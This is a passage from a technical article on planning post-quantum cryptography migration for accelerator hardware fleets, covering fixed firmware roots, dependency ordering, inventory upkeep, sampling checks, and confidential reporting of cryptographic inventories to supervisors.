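When buying, the buyer should assume from the start that an undisclosed root is fixed. Otherwise a vendor that admits to a fixed root would rank below one that says nothing. Hurst suggests asking the vendor to show how to change the algorithm its device uses to verify firmware. If the change would require replacing the board, the buyer can still choose another product.

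### Why post-quantum signatures arrive late

Six months for an update may be optimistic. According to Ivezic's *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (2026), MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, found that post-quantum key exchange is already shipping while signatures lag. Valsorda similarly reports from engineering practice that ML-DSA certificates are far less available than the hybrid key exchange that combines ML-KEM with the curve X25519. Only 7% of the IT and security leaders surveyed for DigiCert's *The Quantum Execution Gap* (2026) had deployed quantum-safe or hybrid certificates on a meaningful scale. DigiCert sells certificates and gains from urgency, but its result agrees with the other two.

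These findings concern products and certificates in general, and a boot ROM is harder to change than either. Government buyers face a further delay because they need validated modules. R Street Institute reports that only 16 post-quantum implementations had FIPS 140-3 certification in September 2026.

Official deadlines are also weak evidence of when the work will be finished. Hurst cites DNSSEC, a system of signatures for internet domain names, which OMB told agencies to adopt by December 2009. Nearly seventeen years later, NIST could still find unsigned federal domains.

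If an update takes 24 months instead of six, the updatable accelerator's score rises from 81 to 252. An owner should therefore record the vendor's promised delivery date for the update, and lower U only after testing the update. The update must also make the device reject the old algorithm.

Entries for session key exchange belong in a separate queue, because attackers may already be recording traffic to decrypt later. Both Valsorda and Hurst would start with key exchange. The software is available, so an owner can upgrade now while negotiating with vendors about boot ROMs.

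### Putting the work in order

A migration schedule has to account for dependencies between components as well as their ranking. Loebenberger, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Formalization of Cryptographic Migration* that a CBOM or a software bill of materials supports only a simple risk assessment, after which people upgrade whatever looks most exposed or happens to have an update. They represent a migration as a graph, in which an arrow from one component to another means that the first can't migrate before the second. Components that depend on each other, directly or through a chain, form a "migration cluster" and have to migrate together. The owner repeatedly picks a cluster that depends on nothing outside itself, migrates it and removes it from the graph.

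A GPU can't usefully sign its attestations with ML-DSA until the vendor's certificate authority can certify the new key and the customer's verifier can check it. The GPU's inventory entry therefore has arrows to the authority and the verifier, even if the GPU has a much higher score. Two chips that encrypt the link between them form a cluster if each supports only one algorithm at a time, because the owner has to upgrade them together. If one of them can support both the old and new algorithms for a while, the owner can upgrade them separately. R Street Institute finds a similar dependency in the NSA's six steps, since nobody can issue new certificates before the new certificate authorities exist.

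Loebenberger and colleagues prove that, in their model, some cluster is always ready to migrate. They also prove that reasonably large projects can be expected to have complicated dependencies, which prevent teams from doing the migration steps in parallel. The first result assumes that every component can eventually migrate. A fixed root can migrate only if the owner replaces the chip, so any component that must wait for it also has to wait for new hardware. The owner can find these components by following the CBOM's dependency links back from each fixed root.

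### Keeping the records current

Some events change the facts in an entry, and others change only its rank.

| Event | What to check |
|---|---|
| Firmware release | Signature algorithm, measurements, whether the old version still runs |
| Board or card swap | Part number, stepping, external roots of trust, owner-installed certificates |
| New stepping | Boot ROM and fuse settings; add a new type-level record until the vendor confirms they are the same |
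| Certificate change | Key, issuer, expiry date, whether the old certificate still works |
| New vendor statement or validation record | Outcome and confidence for every matching part number |
| News of an attack or a changed deadline | Scores for all entries that use the algorithm |
| Longer service life, resale or disposal | Retirement date, or removal from the fleet |

Board swaps are easy to miss because the server keeps its name and usually its place on the asset list. A technician may replace a GPU board that has an external root of trust with one that doesn't, and the server will run as before. The owner can catch these swaps by making an inventory check part of closing the repair ticket. The removed board should keep its inventory entry while it is stored as a spare, since someone may install it in another server.

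Each type-level record needs a named owner who follows the vendor's announcements and follows up on unanswered questions. The people who run a site are better placed to maintain its device entries. Every "unknown" should list who will next try to resolve it and when.

Discovery tools also create a maintenance problem. Loebenberger and colleagues note that even small installations can yield tens of thousands of components. Bill Newhouse of NIST told a conference in October 2026 that agencies may receive many CBOMs without knowing how they connect, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Post-Quantum Readiness Starts With Visibility, Experts Say*. At the same event, Emily Fox of Red Hat, a software company, argued that a static search isn't enough and that organisations also need data on which algorithms their running systems actually negotiate. An owner can collect this data continuously for network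 connections and SPDM sessions, but not for boot ROMs.

Sampling can catch errors between scans. If a fraction q of the entries is wrong, a random sample of n entries misses every error with a probability of about (1 − q)^n. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, the owner needs a sample of 59 if 5% of the entries are wrong, or 299 if 1% are. For each sampled device, someone should repeat the query and compare the part number on the board with the entry. The owner should draw the sample from purchase records, because a list built from the last scan omits devices that didn't respond.

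Sampling is a poor way to find rare exceptions. If ten cards in a fleet of 8,000 have an unusual stepping, a sample of 299 has about a 32% chance of including one. Automatically comparing every card's firmware hash is a better way to find them.

Progress figures depend heavily on what the owner counts. In the earlier example of 1,000 servers with 24,000 devices, the inventory had 24 type-level records. Suppose the only unknown is how the GPUs' boot ROM checks firmware. Then 1 record in 24 is unknown, or about 4%, but the 8,000 GPUs make up a third of the devices. Useful measures include:

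- the share of purchased devices that have an entry
- the share of devices with an unknown firmware root
- the share of entries with signed or verified evidence
- the age of the oldest unanswered question to a vendor

A manager who rewards staff only for reducing unknowns will encourage them to guess. The owner can discourage guessing by counting an unknown as resolved only when the entry cites new evidence.

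### Who should see the inventory

Ivezic (2026) warns in *Your CBOM Is a Target List With a Long Half-Life* that a CBOM ranks an organisation's weakest cryptography, that it stays useful to attackers for years, and that no standard covers how to protect it. The long useful life is particularly relevant to accelerators. An entry for a web server may be out of date after the next update, but an accurate entry for a fixed root in a chip delivered in 2026 will still be accurate in 2032.

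The case for openness is that a chip's algorithm choices are facts about a product, and hiding them mainly hurts buyers. An attacker can buy one chip, or read its firmware files, and study it for as long as necessary, while a buyer needs to know which algorithms it uses before signing the contract. Hurst similarly argues that a public advisory on requirements gives buyers something to cite to their own purchasing departments and reaches all vendors at the same time. He is not arguing that fleet owners should publish their CBOMs.

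The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different records.

| Record | Example | Suitable readers |
|---|---|---|
| Type-level facts | The Tern 1, stepping A0, checks firmware only with ECDSA on P-384 | Anyone |
| Site-level records | Hall 3 has 4,000 Tern 1 chips, 200 of them without an external root of trust | The inventory team and auditors |
| Rankings and repair plans | Those 200 chips will keep running until 2031 | The few people who plan the work |

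Vendors are best placed to publish facts about a chip type, because an owner that published them about its own chips would also reveal what it had bought. Vendors have their own reasons for secrecy, but knowing that an algorithm can't be changed helps an attacker little without a chip's location and a way to reach it. The case for publishing site-level records is much weaker, since a buyer elsewhere gains nothing from knowing what is in a particular data hall.

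An owner who shares site-level records should send them over a connection with post-quantum key exchange. Otherwise an eavesdropper could record a CBOM in 2026, decrypt it in 2029 and have information that stays accurate until a chip it describes is retired in 2032. The file also needs a signature, preferably a post-quantum one. Without a signature, an attacker could change "fixed" to "updatable" in a few type-level records and remove thousands of chips from a replacement plan without access to any of the machines.

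### Reporting without handing over the CBOM

Regulators, insurers and customers may need to know how exposed a fleet is without seeing every entry. The simplest report is a table of counts, such as the number of accelerators by root outcome and algorithm. The reader has to trust the owner's arithmetic, and small numbers can reveal too much. If only one company in a sector uses a particular chip, the sector's count for that chip is the company's count. Comparing two successive reports can also reveal a purchase. If the count of fixed roots rises by exactly 4,096 in the month after a company announces a new cluster, the increase shows which kind of chip it bought. Publishers can reduce both kinds of disclosure by rounding figures, merging small groups and reporting less often.

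Supervisors can also count quantum-vulnerable cryptography and measure dependence on particular vendors across a sector without collecting any CBOM, according to *Sector-Wide Cryptographic Exposure Without CBOMs* (Ivezic, 2026). Scans of public servers can provide such counts for web certificates and key exchange, but they can't inspect a boot ROM. For hardware, a supervisor could ask chip vendors how many of each part number they sold to the sector and combine those figures with the facts known about each chip type. The result would be an estimate, since owners resell chips, move them abroad and retire them early.

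A zero-knowledge proof would let an owner prove a statement about its records without revealing them. The owner first publishes a hash computed from all the records, which commits it to one version of them. Each record is mixed with random data before hashing so that nobody can guess its contents. The owner then computes a proof that the hashed records list, for example, fewer than 500 accelerators with fixed elliptic-curve roots. The supervisor checks the proof against the hash and learns only that the statement is true of those records.

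The records could still be false. To connect them to real chips, the proof would have to cover each device's signed attestation and the vendor's signed statement of the device's type. An owner could also leave devices out, so the supervisor would need an independent count of devices. Many of the most compact proof systems use pairing-based cryptography, which is on the list of algorithms that the NSA told operators to look for. If an attack broke the underlying curves, an owner might be able to forge a proof. Hash-based proof systems avoid this risk but produce longer proofs.

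A supervisor could get much of the benefit from the commitment alone. After the owner publishes the hash, the supervisor picks 59 records at random and inspects only those records and the devices they describe, so the rest of the inventory stays private. If 5% of the records were wrong, the supervisor would have a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

It is unclear whether anyone has tried zero-knowledge proofs on hardware roots. They would have the same gap as an ordinary inventory, because no proof can supply an algorithm that the vendor hasn't disclosed. An owner could at least prove how many of its roots have unknown algorithms and which chip models contain them. If most of these roots across a sector were in a few chip models, the supervisor could ask the vendors of those models once, on behalf of every owner.
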